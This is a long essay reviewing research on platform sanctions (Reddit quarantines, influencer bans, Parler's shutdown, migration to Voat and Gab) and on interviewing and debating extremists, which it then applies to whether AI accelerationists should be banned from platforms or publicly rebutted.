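Companies that run online platforms can restrict a movement more directly than an editor who refuses to cover it, because they host its posts and followers. They can hide its posts, suspend its leaders or remove it altogether. Critics of the movement ask for these sanctions so that fewer people will come across it, while opponents of bans warn that members will regroup somewhere worse. Both predictions have often come true, the first for the general public and the second for the movement's members.

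### From a warning screen to a missing website

Reddit is made up of communities called subreddits, and one of its milder sanctions against a whole subreddit is the quarantine. Anyone who tries to visit a quarantined subreddit first sees a warning and has to choose to continue. Reddit also drops the subreddit from its search results, recommendations and page of popular posts. Members can keep posting as before. A quarantine therefore makes people less likely to stumble on the subreddit, but it gives members little reason to leave.

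A temporary ban suspends an account and serves as a warning of harsher penalties. A permanent ban, which most people call deplatforming, removes a person or community and cuts the movement's reach on that site. Banning a community also removes the place where its members met, so some of them may drift away. The harshest sanction comes from infrastructure companies, such as those that rent out servers or protect websites from attack. If they drop a customer, the whole site can go offline until it finds another supplier.

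Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, studied two large quarantines. In September 2018 Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum with more than 250,000 subscribers. In June 2019 it quarantined r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump with more than 750,000 subscribers and a reputation for racist posts. The researchers compared the six months before each quarantine with the six months after, using other subreddits to account for changes across Reddit. The flow of new users fell by 79.5% on r/TheRedPill and by 58% on r/The_Donald.

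That result counts against the Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something draws attention to it. The warning about shocking content may have attracted some curious people, but the forums lost far more casual visitors. Existing members reacted less. They posted about half as much as before on r/TheRedPill and about the same amount on r/The_Donald. Their use of misogynistic or racist language hardly changed on either forum.

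*Make Reddit Great Again* (2022) tracked toxicity, or how hateful or abusive comments were, on r/The_Donald. Toxicity dropped sharply after Reddit quarantined the forum, but about six months later it was higher than before the quarantine. Reddit later restricted who could post there. After both sanctions, the affected users shared more polarised and less factual news. Toxicity is a rough guide to extremism, since it can include harmless rudeness and miss a politely worded call for ethnic cleansing, but the change in news sources also suggests that users became more extreme.

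### How far a ban shrinks an audience

*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest study of bans. It covers 165 bans of 101 influencers, including Alex Jones and the British media personality Katie Hopkins, by YouTube, Facebook, Instagram or Twitter between 2016 and 2021. The researchers counted Google searches for each influencer and views of the influencer's Wikipedia page, neither of which depends on a particular social media site. Earlier studies had mostly counted posts on one or two sites, which misses people who watch without posting and people who follow a banned influencer elsewhere.

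Interest in an influencer can fade without a ban, so they used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared each banned influencer with others whom platforms would ban later but had not banned yet. They measured attention in logarithms, so that changes are proportional:

effect of the ban = (change for the banned influencer) − (change for influencers not yet banned)

Suppose that searches for a banned influencer fall to 30% of their earlier level over a year, while searches for the comparison group fall to 81%. Since 0.30 divided by 0.81 is about 0.37, the estimated effect of the ban is a 63% fall. This estimate is right only if both groups would have followed the same path without the ban. They did follow parallel paths in the year before the ban until the last month, when attention to the influencers about to be banned rose sharply.

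Attention also jumped in the month of the ban, but this Streisand effect was brief. After 12 months, bans had reduced Google searches by 63% (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%) and Wikipedia views by 43% (24% to 57%).

Bans reduce attention to famous influencers by a larger percentage than attention to obscure ones. The researchers split the influencers by how much attention they had received a year before the ban. The top third had averaged about 13,000 Wikipedia views a day, and the rest about 100. A ban that left an obscure influencer with half the usual Google searches would leave a famous one with about a fifth. The difference on Wikipedia was smaller but in the same direction. Editorial silence, by contrast, seems to do the most good while a movement is still unknown.

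Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no significant difference between temporary and permanent bans, and they recommend that platforms consider temporary ones. They suspect that influencers who get their accounts back behave better for fear of losing them again. That may be right, but the estimated difference between the two kinds of ban is very imprecise. The Google results are compatible with temporary bans working much better or much worse than permanent ones.

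The researchers also argue that their estimate probably understates the effect of bans, because the scandal that prompts a ban should raise attention. In the long run, however, a scandal can reduce attention. The far-right commentator Milo Yiannopoulos, whom Twitter banned in 2016, later lost his job at Breitbart News for saying that sex between adults and young teenage boys could be consensual. Someone who behaves badly enough to lose a Twitter account may also be about to lose employers, sponsors and invitations, and would then have lost some of that attention even without a ban.

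A ban has a larger effect on the platform that imposes it. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*, Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021) examined the bans of Jones, Yiannopoulos and the comedian Owen Benjamin. Tweets that mentioned them fell by an average of 92% over six months. Some of this drop may have occurred simply because nobody can reply to a banned account. But the three men's keenest supporters also tweeted about 13% less, and the toxicity of their tweets fell by about 6%. Many of the offensive ideas that the three had promoted also became less popular on Twitter.

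### Where banned users go

The main objection to bans is that the audience moves elsewhere. In January 2021 about 2.3 million people a day used Parler, a social network popular with conspiracy theorists and the far right. After Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol on January 6, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, which was offline from January 11 to February 25. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe sites, all of whom had agreed to let the Nielsen Company track their devices.

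Parler users became less likely to visit Parler on a given day, by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 on phones. They also became more likely to visit other fringe sites, such as Gab and Rumble, by 10.9 points on computers and 15.9 on phones. Their total use of fringe sites did not fall significantly.

Bans can halve the attention that influencers receive, yet Parler's users stayed as active as before when the site was shut down. In their later study of influencers, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how people come across the material. Many people saw Jones on YouTube or Twitter because an algorithm or a friend put him in front of them, and they did not go looking for him when he disappeared. People on Parler had sought the material out, and they looked for it elsewhere when Amazon shut the site down.

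A movement copes better with a ban if it has time to prepare. r/The_Donald had a year between its quarantine and its ban. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) reports that the forum's moderators used the time to build a backup site, thedonald.win, and kept posts promoting it at the top of the subreddit. VOX-Pol, a research network that studies online extremism, lists a 2025 report on four extremist websites in the United States which found that losing services such as hosting can make a site less popular, especially if it happens without warning. Escalating gradually is fairer to the people a platform sanctions, but it also gives organised groups time to prepare a move.

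A site that suddenly loses the services it relies on may still recover. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) examines a campaign in August 2022 to drive Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment, off the internet. The forum lost its protection against attacks that flood a site with traffic, then moved between suppliers and went offline more than once. It was stable again after a second recovery in October.

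### The refugees on Voat

Voat, an imitation of Reddit with very few rules, ran from 2014 to 2020. *I Can't Keep It Up* (2022) describes how new users arrived after Reddit banned hateful subreddits in 2015, a conspiracy forum in 2016, an incel forum in 2017 and several QAnon forums in 2018. (QAnon was a conspiracy theory that Trump was secretly fighting a ring of powerful child abusers.) Voat remained unstable despite gaining users. The first wave overloaded its servers, PayPal stopped processing its payments, and in 2017 it was asking users for money to stay open.

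Voat also had ordinary communities for video games or funny pictures. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) tracked six of them. The communities' average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.12 in late 2015 to more than 0.24 by mid-2018 and then levelled off. Similar communities on Reddit changed little. Newcomers made up 60% to 80% of active users on Voat in most periods, but few became prominent, and they mostly talked to each other. By the time later arrivals mixed with established users, many of the established users had themselves come during earlier waves.

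The researchers could not tell which newcomers came from banned subreddits, and a site with so few rules might have grown more toxic anyway. They describe the pattern without claiming that the bans caused it. Still, the bans may have harmed people on the other site, most of whom had no part in the dispute, and that harm is easy to miss when looking only at Reddit.

The users who left Reddit for Voat were also few by Reddit's standards. Across the six Voat communities, the number of regular participants peaked at 11,267 in July 2015 and later settled between 2,000 and 3,000. Reddit's forum for funny pictures alone averaged about 250,000 active users a month.

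Migration to other platforms after a ban differed from group to group. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) compared activity on Voat in the 90 days before and after several Reddit bans. After Reddit banned r/FatPeopleHate, a forum for mocking overweight people, posts and comments in the matching Voat community rose from 180 to 46,750. After it banned the QAnon forum r/GreatAwakening, they rose from 3,727 to 36,051. Activity on Voat by the r/CringeAnarchy group rose shortly before its ban, peaked at about the time of the ban and then declined.

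Ahmed also looked at how often people on Voat talked about moving there. In the r/FatPeopleHate community, this talk fell from 3.8% of posts and comments to 0.6%, even as activity rose sharply. About four in five of the posts that an automated search flagged as migration talk were about something else. A researcher who measures migration by counting posts about censorship and fresh starts could easily miss a large one or report one that never happened.

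In *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) compared users of r/FatPeopleHate with users of the QAnon community r/GreatAwakening. Some of each group moved to Voat, but the QAnon users were more likely to rebuild their old social ties there. This may be because people who believe they share a secret about the world have more reason to find each other again than people who share a taste for mockery.

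Banned users who move to another platform can become very active in a place where few people disagree with them, but they do not reliably become more abusive. Studies that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues review matched banned Twitter users with accounts of the same name on Gab, and found that they became more active and more toxic there. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, studied Gettr, another site popular with the far right. Users whom Twitter had banned were five times as active on Gettr as people who still used both sites, and they stayed longer, but greater use of Gettr did not bring a substantial rise in toxicity. People who used both sites were more toxic on Twitter, where they could start arguments with opponents.

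### The bans after the attack on the Capitol

The largest test of bans on a mainstream site came in January 2021, when Twitter removed Trump and about 70,000 other accounts. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024), a Nature study by David Lazer and colleagues, followed more than 500,000 active users and found that less misinformation circulated afterwards. According to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, only 1,361 of the 599,686 people in the wider sample lost their accounts, or about one in 440. A platform can apparently cut the spread of false claims by removing a very small share of its users. The size of the effect is hard to judge, though, because Trump's campaign to overturn the election was collapsing in the same weeks.

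Bans can also affect neighbouring groups differently. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* examined vaccine-sceptical posts, which the bans did not target. These posts fell steeply in a community of American right-wing leaders that had included Trump's account but rose in related right-wing communities, so checking only the first community would have made the bans look successful.

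*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) draws on a survey of Twitter users that the researchers happened to have run just before and after the 2020 election. This let them see how people of different politics reacted, judging each person's position by the news sites they linked to. For comparison, they found Reddit accounts that had behaved similarly before January 2021, since Reddit users experienced the same news events without the same bans.

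Immediately after the bans, people on Twitter linked to more extreme sites, and liberals and conservatives moved further apart. Within a few weeks the extremity of the linked sites had returned to its earlier level, and it kept falling. The Reddit accounts did not show this pattern. Few people advertised other platforms. Before the bans, 16 accounts had linked to Gab, BitChute or Parler. Afterwards 23 did, only two of them more than ten times.

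This suggests a short-lived backlash followed by moderation, but only among people who stayed. Of the original 1,778 accounts, 443 had disappeared or gone quiet by April 2022, and conservatives were more likely to be among them. Anyone who left Twitter for Gab in disgust would have dropped out of the main analysis. The researchers also caution that their results don't prove the bans caused the changes.

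### Whether bans make martyrs

When platforms banned Jones in 2018, he said the bans would make him stronger, and curious people then downloaded his app, which seemed to prove him right. The idea that bans create martyrs combines two claims. The first is that a ban wins over outsiders, who wonder what the authorities are afraid of. The search data give this little support beyond the first month or so. The second is that a ban brings existing members closer together.

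A credible theory in social psychology supports the second claim. It holds that people take part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, so they feel an attack on the group as an attack on themselves and draw closer to other members. On this view, a ban could give loosely connected followers a shared grievance and a clearer sense of who their enemy is.

*Subdued but Unbroken*, by Zhong and Zhang, examines Twitter's removal of 133 official accounts of the Proud Boys, a far-right group known for street fights, in August 2018. The researchers analysed more than 12 million tweets by 9,728 of the group's followers, from the year before the ban to the year after. They measured unity by how often followers used the group's hashtags and slang, shared links to right-wing news sites and retweeted each other. Overall, the ban had little effect on these measures. It did not break up the group's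 following or clearly strengthen it, and if anything, followers began to look for contacts outside the group.

Zhong and Zhang had to leave out 16,289 followers whose accounts Twitter later suspended or whose tweets were private. These followers may well have been the most committed, so the results would not show a rally among them.

*Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) studied six occasions when Facebook removed the known members of a hate organisation. On average, the organisations' audiences then saw and produced less hateful content. The study also found signs of a short-term backlash among the people closest to the removed members, while people at the edge of the audience became less engaged. Both researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, so they had access to data that outsiders lack, but their employer had an interest in the results.

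Martyrdom could help a movement keep its members even if it attracts no recruits. The hypothetical movement described earlier had 10,000 members, gained 1,000 recruits a month and lost 8% of its members each month. If a sanction cut recruitment by 58%, as the quarantine did on r/The_Donald, 420 people would join each month and membership would shrink towards 5,250. But if resentment also halved the share who leave, to 4%, membership would settle at 10,500, slightly more than it started with. No study here has measured the share who leave well enough to show how often that happens.

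### What a recovery forum can tell us

In *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025) tried to study directly whether people leave the "manosphere" after moderation. The manosphere is a loose collection of anti-feminist movements that includes incels, Men Going Their Own Way (who advise men to avoid women) and readers of r/TheRedPill. The team tested whether r/exredpill, a Reddit forum where people who want to get out of these movements support each other, became busier when Reddit sanctioned manosphere subreddits. They used 48 other subreddits with a similar mix of users to estimate what would have happened without the sanctions.

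| Reddit's action | Change in activity on r/exredpill | First-time posters | Extra posters from the sanctioned communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine of r/Braincels (incels) and r/TheRedPill, 2018 | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Ban of r/Braincels, 2019 | Up 88% | Up 174% | 46 |
| Quarantine of r/MGTOW (Men Going Their Own Way), 2020 | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |
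| Ban of r/MGTOW, 2021 | Up 65% | Up 32% | 21 |

Activity rose more after bans than after violent events connected with the manosphere, such as the 2018 Toronto van attack, which was followed by a 22% rise. Russo and colleagues think that a ban cuts people off from their friends in the movement, making them more likely to hear other views, while a quarantine leaves those friendships in place. This explanation is plausible, but the effect of quarantines is uncertain. Activity rose by an estimated 15% after one quarantine and 39% after the other, and the data were too noisy to tell whether either rise was real.

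The percentages look large partly because r/exredpill is small. The data included about 50,000 users of r/Braincels and 122,500 of r/MGTOW over the subreddits' lifetimes, so the 46 extra people from r/Braincels were about one in 1,100 and the 21 from r/MGTOW about one in 5,800. Many users had stopped posting long before the bans, so these fractions understate the reaction among current members, but even ten times as many people would be a small minority.

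Posting on r/exredpill also does not show that someone has changed his mind. He might have come to jeer, though the researchers read 200 comments and found that 94% neither supported the manosphere nor attacked the forum. He might also have lost his usual place to talk about women and dating and moved to a similar forum that was still open. Many first-time posters had never posted in the sanctioned communities, and could have been worried girlfriends or people who had read about the ban. The researchers did not establish how many people kept their new views or returned to their old ones.

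The forum's posts also don't record everyone who left. Someone who loses interest can leave without posting about it, and someone who wants a new identity may open a new account, so Russo and colleagues regard their figures as a minimum. They may be right about the number who left, but the forum contains no information about people who responded to a ban by joining a harsher site. To find out whether a ban changed more minds for the better or for the worse, a researcher would need to follow the same members wherever they went and ask them what they believed.

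### A smaller audience with a more committed core

Most of these findings fit together if a movement has a large casual audience and a small core. A ban removes the movement from the places where casual followers spend their time, and few of them follow it elsewhere. Core members do, because their friends are there and the cause matters to them. Zhong and Zhang recount that Kiwi Farms, for example, lost many casual users while its core members stayed active, and that some newcomers arrived who were more toxic.

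This also explains how a ban can make a community look more hateful even if no member behaves differently. Suppose a forum has 900 casual members, who write something hateful in 5% of their posts, and 100 core members, who do so in 30%. If everyone posts once a day, 75 of the 1,000 daily posts are hateful, or 7.5%. After a ban, the forum moves to an obscure site, and only 180 casual members and 80 core members follow. If they behave as before, 33 of the 260 daily posts are hateful, or 12.7%. The share of posts that are hateful has risen, but the number of hateful posts has fallen by more than half.

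The example doesn't explain everything, because the Gab studies compared individuals with their own earlier behavior and still found that they grew more toxic. Whether a smaller but more toxic audience is an improvement depends on what a critic fears. A health official who wants fewer people to hear that vaccines are poison should welcome the smaller audience. A police officer who worries about the next mass shooting may be more concerned with the 80 people who moved, who now have fewer moderate voices around them and are harder to watch. Some people also keep accounts on both kinds of site and can go on recruiting by replying to others on the mainstream one.

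### Why bans barely apply to AI accelerationists

Platforms ban people for breaking rules, and supporting accelerationism doesn't break any. Of the 165 bans that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied, 116 were for hate, harassment or incitement to violence and 23 were for misinformation or manipulating the platform. The other 26 had less common or unclear reasons, such as lewd content. Reddit reserves quarantines for communities that its average user would find highly offensive, or that promote hoaxes. The opinion that governments should leave AI companies alone is neither highly offensive nor a hoax. Platforms can still ban an accelerationist for harassing a researcher, as they can anyone else.

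American law lets private platforms remove almost anything they like. But if one banned accelerationists for their views, it would give them much better evidence of persecution than Jones had. Their leaders already argue that safety is a pretext for a few people to control what everyone else may build, and a ban at the request of AI safety advocates would look like proof. Accelerationists could also move to a new platform more easily than most banned groups, because they have venture capitalist friends who could fund one, whereas Voat had to beg its users for money.

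A ban would also do little to reduce accelerationism's influence. It mainly keeps people from coming across a movement by accident, and the investors and engineers whose decisions matter most in AI can easily find Andreessen's essays.

A platform could still reduce the reach of accelerationism's most provocative posts without singling out the movement. If Verdon did design his persona to suit Twitter's old algorithm, as he says, a site that stopped promoting posts for making people angry would take away some of his advantage. The same change would also reduce the audience of the angriest AI safety advocates.

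## Interviews, debates and rebuttals

AI accelerationists rarely break a platform's rules, so they will go on speaking in public. A producer has to decide whether to invite one onto a programme, and a critic who hears about the invitation has to decide whether to turn up and argue. Disputes about "giving someone a platform" tend to treat these as one decision, although they call for different evidence.

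The producer needs to compare an audience that hears the speaker with one that doesn't, while the critic needs to compare an audience that hears both the speaker and a reply with one that hears only the speaker. A reply could do a lot of good even if the programme as a whole does harm. In that case, the producer should not have invited the speaker, but the critic should still go.

### Two activists and a weather report

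Bolet and Foos (2025), in *Media Platforming and the Normalisation of Extreme Right Views*, tested the producer's decision using two interviews that Sky News broadcast in 2018. In the Australian interview, Blair Cottrell, former leader of the far-right United Patriots Front, said that Australia should turn away immigrants from very different cultures, and blamed crime on "African gangs". The interviewer did not challenge these claims, and the channel later apologised. In the British interview, Tommy Robinson, a co-founder of the English Defence League, praised a halt to mosque building and called for a travel ban to keep out refugees from failed states. His interviewer challenged him, for example by asking for his source when he wrongly claimed that immigrants commit most rapes.

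The researchers recruited 5,062 Australians and 5,482 Britons to resemble each country's adult population. Some participants heard extracts of up to two and a half minutes from their own country's interview, and others heard a weather report. The Britons who heard Robinson heard him either with the journalist's challenges or with the challenges cut out. Straight afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed with the activist's claims and estimated what percentage of their compatriots agreed. The table shows how the interview listeners' answers differed from those of people who heard the weather report, in points out of 100.

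| Interview | Agreement with the claims | Perceived support for the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, unchallenged | Up 3 to 4 | Up 2 to 3 |
| Britain, unchallenged | Up 3 to 5 | Up 6 |
| Britain, challenged | No change | Up 2 |

On average, listeners did not recoil from either man's views, as people who invite extremists sometimes hope they will. The journalist's questions stopped Robinson from winning people over, but those who heard the questions agreed with him as much as those who heard a weather report. According to Bolet and Foos, tough interviewing seems to keep extremists from gaining support without reducing the support they already have.

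About two thirds of the Britons who heard Robinson identified him as far right, whether or not the journalist challenged him. Socially liberal listeners did not react against him. The unchallenged interviews seemed to influence them less than they influenced people with more authoritarian attitudes, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Bolet and Foos estimate that if 50,000 people watched Cottrell, about 2,000 of them may have moved to the right. This treats the average rise of 4 points as 4% of viewers changing their minds. The same average could result from most viewers shifting slightly and nobody changing sides, which would matter much less to a movement looking for recruits.

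Comparing the interview with a weather report also makes leaving the speaker out look better than it might be in practice. A broadcaster who drops an interview about immigration may replace it with another item about immigration, which could also change opinions.

### A damaged speaker and a more popular idea

Britons who heard the weather report guessed, on average, that 34% of the public agreed with Robinson's claims. Those who heard him unchallenged guessed about 40%, and those who heard the journalist challenge him guessed about 36%. The challenge therefore removed all of the measured effect on agreement but only about two thirds of the effect on perceived support.

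A likely explanation is that listeners treat the invitation as evidence of public support. They may assume that a broadcaster would not bother with someone whom nobody supports, and hostile questions do nothing to weaken that inference. But if this were the full explanation, an interview on a major television channel should have raised perceived support more than one on somebody's YouTube channel. Bolet and Foos told some participants that the clip came from Sky News and others that it came from YouTube, and found no reliable difference. They identified the source only briefly, at the start and end of the clip, so this was a weak test. People may also find it easier to imagine others holding an opinion they have just heard.

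Both the challenged and unchallenged interviews hurt Robinson's reputation. Among Britons who heard the weather report, a little over a third considered him respectable and about 45% did not. After the challenged interview, only 27% considered him respectable and about two thirds did not. A critic watching the unchallenged interview might have thought it was going very well because the audience was turning against Robinson, but the audience was also coming to think his ideas were more popular.

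Cottrell did better because hardly anyone had heard of him. Of the Australians who heard the weather report, 87% said they didn't know who he was. Among those who heard his unchallenged interview, about half thought him respectable and about a third did not. Nobody tested a challenged version of the Cottrell interview. Still, a gentle interview seems to help an unknown speaker much more than a notorious one. This fits Whitney Phillips's advice to ask whether a story has already spread beyond the community where it began.

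The British participants who heard Robinson challenged rated his statements as less accurate than the weather group did, but agreed with him just as much. People can evidently accept that a speaker has his facts wrong without changing their opinion of his policy. This resembles the reaction of the Donald Trump supporters who accepted corrections of his claims but liked him no less.

### A reply compared with no reply

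Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch, psychologists at the University of Erfurt, tested the critic's decision in six online experiments published in 2019. The 1,773 participants, from Germany and the United States, heard or read a discussion in which someone denied a well-established scientific finding. In five experiments the denier attacked a vaccine against "dysomeria", a disease the researchers made up. In the other, he argued against action on climate change. Before and after the discussion, participants reported their attitudes and intentions, such as whether they would get the vaccine.

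The researchers varied only what participants heard after the denier's arguments. One group heard no reply. The other three heard a scientist give a topic rebuttal (which answers a claim with facts about its subject), a technique rebuttal (which shows how the argument's form is misleading), or both.

In one exchange, the denier says that nobody should expect people to get vaccinated unless the vaccine is 100% safe. In the topic rebuttal, the scientist replies that the disease is far more dangerous than the vaccine, and that official laboratories independently check every batch. In the technique rebuttal, he explains that the denier is setting an "impossible expectation", because science cannot guarantee that any medical treatment, including aspirin and heart surgery, is completely safe. Unlike the topic rebuttal, which is about this vaccine, the technique rebuttal gives listeners a way to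 recognise the same trick on other subjects.

The discussions made people less favourable to vaccination or climate action, but replies reduced this effect. The next table shows the size of the reduction in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers varied. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Benefit for attitudes | Benefit for intentions |
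|---|---|---|
| Any reply, compared with none | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Technique rebuttal, compared with no technique rebuttal | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Topic rebuttal, compared with no topic rebuttal | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Both rebuttals, compared with only one | 0.14 (may be chance) | 0.09 (may be chance) |

The separate figures for technique and topic rebuttals look weaker than the figure for any reply because they use a different comparison group. The people who heard no technique rebuttal include some who heard a topic rebuttal, which had already helped them. Either kind of rebuttal therefore helps more, compared with silence, than its separate figure shows.

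Using both rebuttals brought no reliable extra benefit, so a speaker with little time on live television can use just one. Schmid and Betsch suggest that critics choose whichever they do better. A vaccine researcher may prefer the facts, while someone who knows less about vaccines can learn to spot five common techniques: citing fake experts, picking out convenient evidence, demanding the impossible, alleging a conspiracy, and using false logic. These techniques recur across subjects, so the same preparation can be used in other debates.

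Replies did not backfire, even among people Schmid and Betsch expected to resist them. An unanswered denier swayed American conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines the most, and in several comparisons a reply also helped most in these groups. Schmid and Betsch had not designed the experiments to compare such groups, so these results are only suggestive, but they count against the common advice not to bother with a difficult audience.

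Even when a scientist was there to reply, audiences in five of the six experiments usually ended up with worse attitudes or intentions than they started with. Schmid and Betsch generally advise critics to turn up, but because of this result they say a critic should refuse if that would cause the organisers to cancel the event.

### When a debate attracts a bigger crowd

Sometimes a speaker will appear anyway, but a debate would draw more people. The critic then has to weigh a weaker effect on each listener against a larger number of listeners. The total effect can be written as:

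total effect = number of listeners × average effect on each listener

Suppose that 10,000 people would hear a speaker unanswered, and that each would move 4 points towards the speaker's view on average. That makes a total of 40,000 points. A debate would attract 30,000 people, including the original 10,000. For the debate to produce a smaller total, it must move the average listener by less than 1.33 points, because 30,000 × 1.33 is about 40,000. The critic's answer must therefore remove more than two thirds of the speaker's effect. More generally, the debate reduces total persuasion only if:

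share of the effect removed > 1 − (audience without the debate ÷ audience with the debate)

| If a debate multiplies the audience by | The answer must remove more than |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% of the effect |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 10 | 90% |

The journalist who interviewed Robinson passes this test on agreement. He removed the whole measured effect, so by this calculation a challenged interview would do less harm than an unchallenged one, however many people it attracted. But Bolet and Foos could measure the effect of the challenged interview only to within about 2 points either way. The true effect might have been 1.5 points instead of zero, in which case a challenged interview with three times the audience would do more harm than an unchallenged one.

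The result is different for perceived support. The unchallenged interview raised it by 6 points, which across 10,000 listeners totals 60,000 points. The challenged interview raised it by 2 points, so it would need 30,000 listeners to reach the same total. With 40,000 listeners, its total would be 80,000, and it would do more than the unchallenged interview to make the movement look popular. The published figures are rounded, so the break-even point is approximate. But a critic who wins the argument in front of a much larger audience could reduce the number of people who agree with a movement while increasing the number who think that others do.

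These examples assume that newcomers react the same way as the speaker's usual audience. Newcomers might react more strongly, because regular listeners have often made up their minds, or less strongly, because many newcomers came to hear the critic. The calculation also leaves out anything else the critic achieves. Someone who debates an accelerationist may introduce thousands of people to the case for AI safety, and could reasonably accept accelerationism spreading slightly further in exchange.

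A critic's reply is more likely to help if it doesn't enlarge the claim's audience much. Joining a programme that was going ahead anyway, or answering an article in the newspaper that printed it, mostly reaches people who would have met the claim without the reply. Advertising a debate for weeks beforehand draws in new people. It also helps if the critic's opponent is already famous. Debating an anonymous account with 300 followers could multiply its audience a thousandfold, and the rebuttal would then have to remove 99.9% of the claim's effect on each listener to offset the increase.

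### One chair for each side

When nearly all the experts are on one side, a debate with one guest for and one against also misleads audiences by making the question look evenly split. Critics of the news media call this false balance. Journalists do it because hearing both sides makes them look fair, and interest groups can exploit the habit by supplying a spokesperson for a weak case. These groups gain most when the facts are clearest, since reporters would otherwise just state them.

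An obvious remedy is to tell people how many experts hold each view. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this is enough. In his main experiment on policy questions, 393 Americans each saw the exact percentages of a real panel of leading economists who agreed and disagreed with one of four statements. For one statement, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. Some participants also read two short comments, one from an economist who agreed with the statement and one from an economist who disagreed.

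When the economists mostly agreed, people who read the two comments thought there was less agreement than people who saw only the percentages, and were less likely to think that economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on questions that divided the panel, such as whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs.

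One explanation Koehler considers is that people struggle to discount an example even when they know how it was chosen. In an older experiment he cites, people watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard and drew conclusions about guards in general, despite learning that he was unusually cruel. In Koehler's own experiments with film reviews, the distortion was larger when participants had to rate each comment, which made them pay attention to it. A television debate could distort viewers' judgment even more, since they spend an hour watching the two guests and perhaps five seconds on the statistic.

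False balance may change what people think about experts more than what they think about the subject. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, showed Americans a mock news article in which mainstream climate scientists presented their research and contrarian scientists rejected it. People who had read the article estimated that 63.5% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing global warming, compared with 68.9% among those who had not. The true figure is about 97%. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the article did not reliably change people's own acceptance of global warming or their support for climate policy. Its main short-run effect was on perceived support among experts, much as the challenged interview with Robinson mainly affected perceived support among the public.

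False balance is harder to avoid when the speaker is powerful. In September 2025 the American president warned that taking paracetamol in pregnancy might cause autism. According to *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review of the evidence and the communication around it, news reports presented his warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid sides. Editors could not have ignored a president on public health, so they could only choose how much weight to give each side. They are in a similar position with accelerationists who have allies in government.

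### More experts, or a warning

A producer who worries about false balance might invite more guests from the side with the better evidence. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three laboratory experiments that tested this approach with 887 people, nearly all students. Participants watched a mock television discussion about the dysomeria vaccine, with either three scientists facing three deniers or five scientists facing one denier.

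The extra scientists made no reliable difference. In the first two experiments, only one person on each side spoke, so viewers may have paid little attention to the silent guests. In the third, everyone spoke and the larger team still did no better, but the researchers had divided the same arguments among the speakers. Five scientists might do better if they brought five times as many good arguments, though few programmes would give them enough time.

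Warning people beforehand worked better. In the second and third experiments, some participants first read a short explanation of false balance, with a warning that they might come across it. The denier then did less damage to their confidence in the vaccine and their intention to get it. The warning also protected their general attitude to the vaccine in the second experiment, but not reliably in the third. It helped whether or not a scientist answered the denier, so it is useful when a guest freezes or the presenter runs out of time.

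The warning's effect was small, and rebuttals explained at least twice as much of the variation in people's responses. Students may also find it easier than other people to apply an abstract warning to the programme they are watching. But a broadcaster could show one general notice before many programmes, while a good rebuttal takes preparation every time.

Cook and colleagues found something similar with newspaper articles. Some participants first read how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public about how far scientists agreed. After then reading the mock climate article, they estimated the scientific consensus at 70.0%, slightly above the estimate from the group that never saw the article. Participants who were instead told beforehand about the 97% consensus estimated it at 86.1% after reading the same article. Those given both the explanation and the statistic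 estimated 83.9%, so explaining the tactic added nothing to the effect of the statistic.

This finding is compatible with Koehler's, although his participants had exact figures and still misjudged expert opinion. All the people he compared had the figures, and he found that two opposing comments made the figures less useful. Cook and colleagues compared people who had the figure with people who did not. A figure can greatly improve people's perception of expert opinion and still leave it partly distorted. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* also describes an experiment in which stating the wider expert consensus led readers to give climate change deniers less weight.

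### Replies under a video

Many people encounter fringe speakers in online videos, where replies appear in the comments. *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer* (Till, Niederkrotenthaler and Naderer, 2025) tested whether such replies help. The study randomly assigned 470 German-speaking adults to watch either a video unrelated to science or four minutes of a real YouTube influencer claiming that medical science rests on lies. Those who watched the influencer saw factual replies, personal attacks on him, a mixture of both, or no comments below the video.

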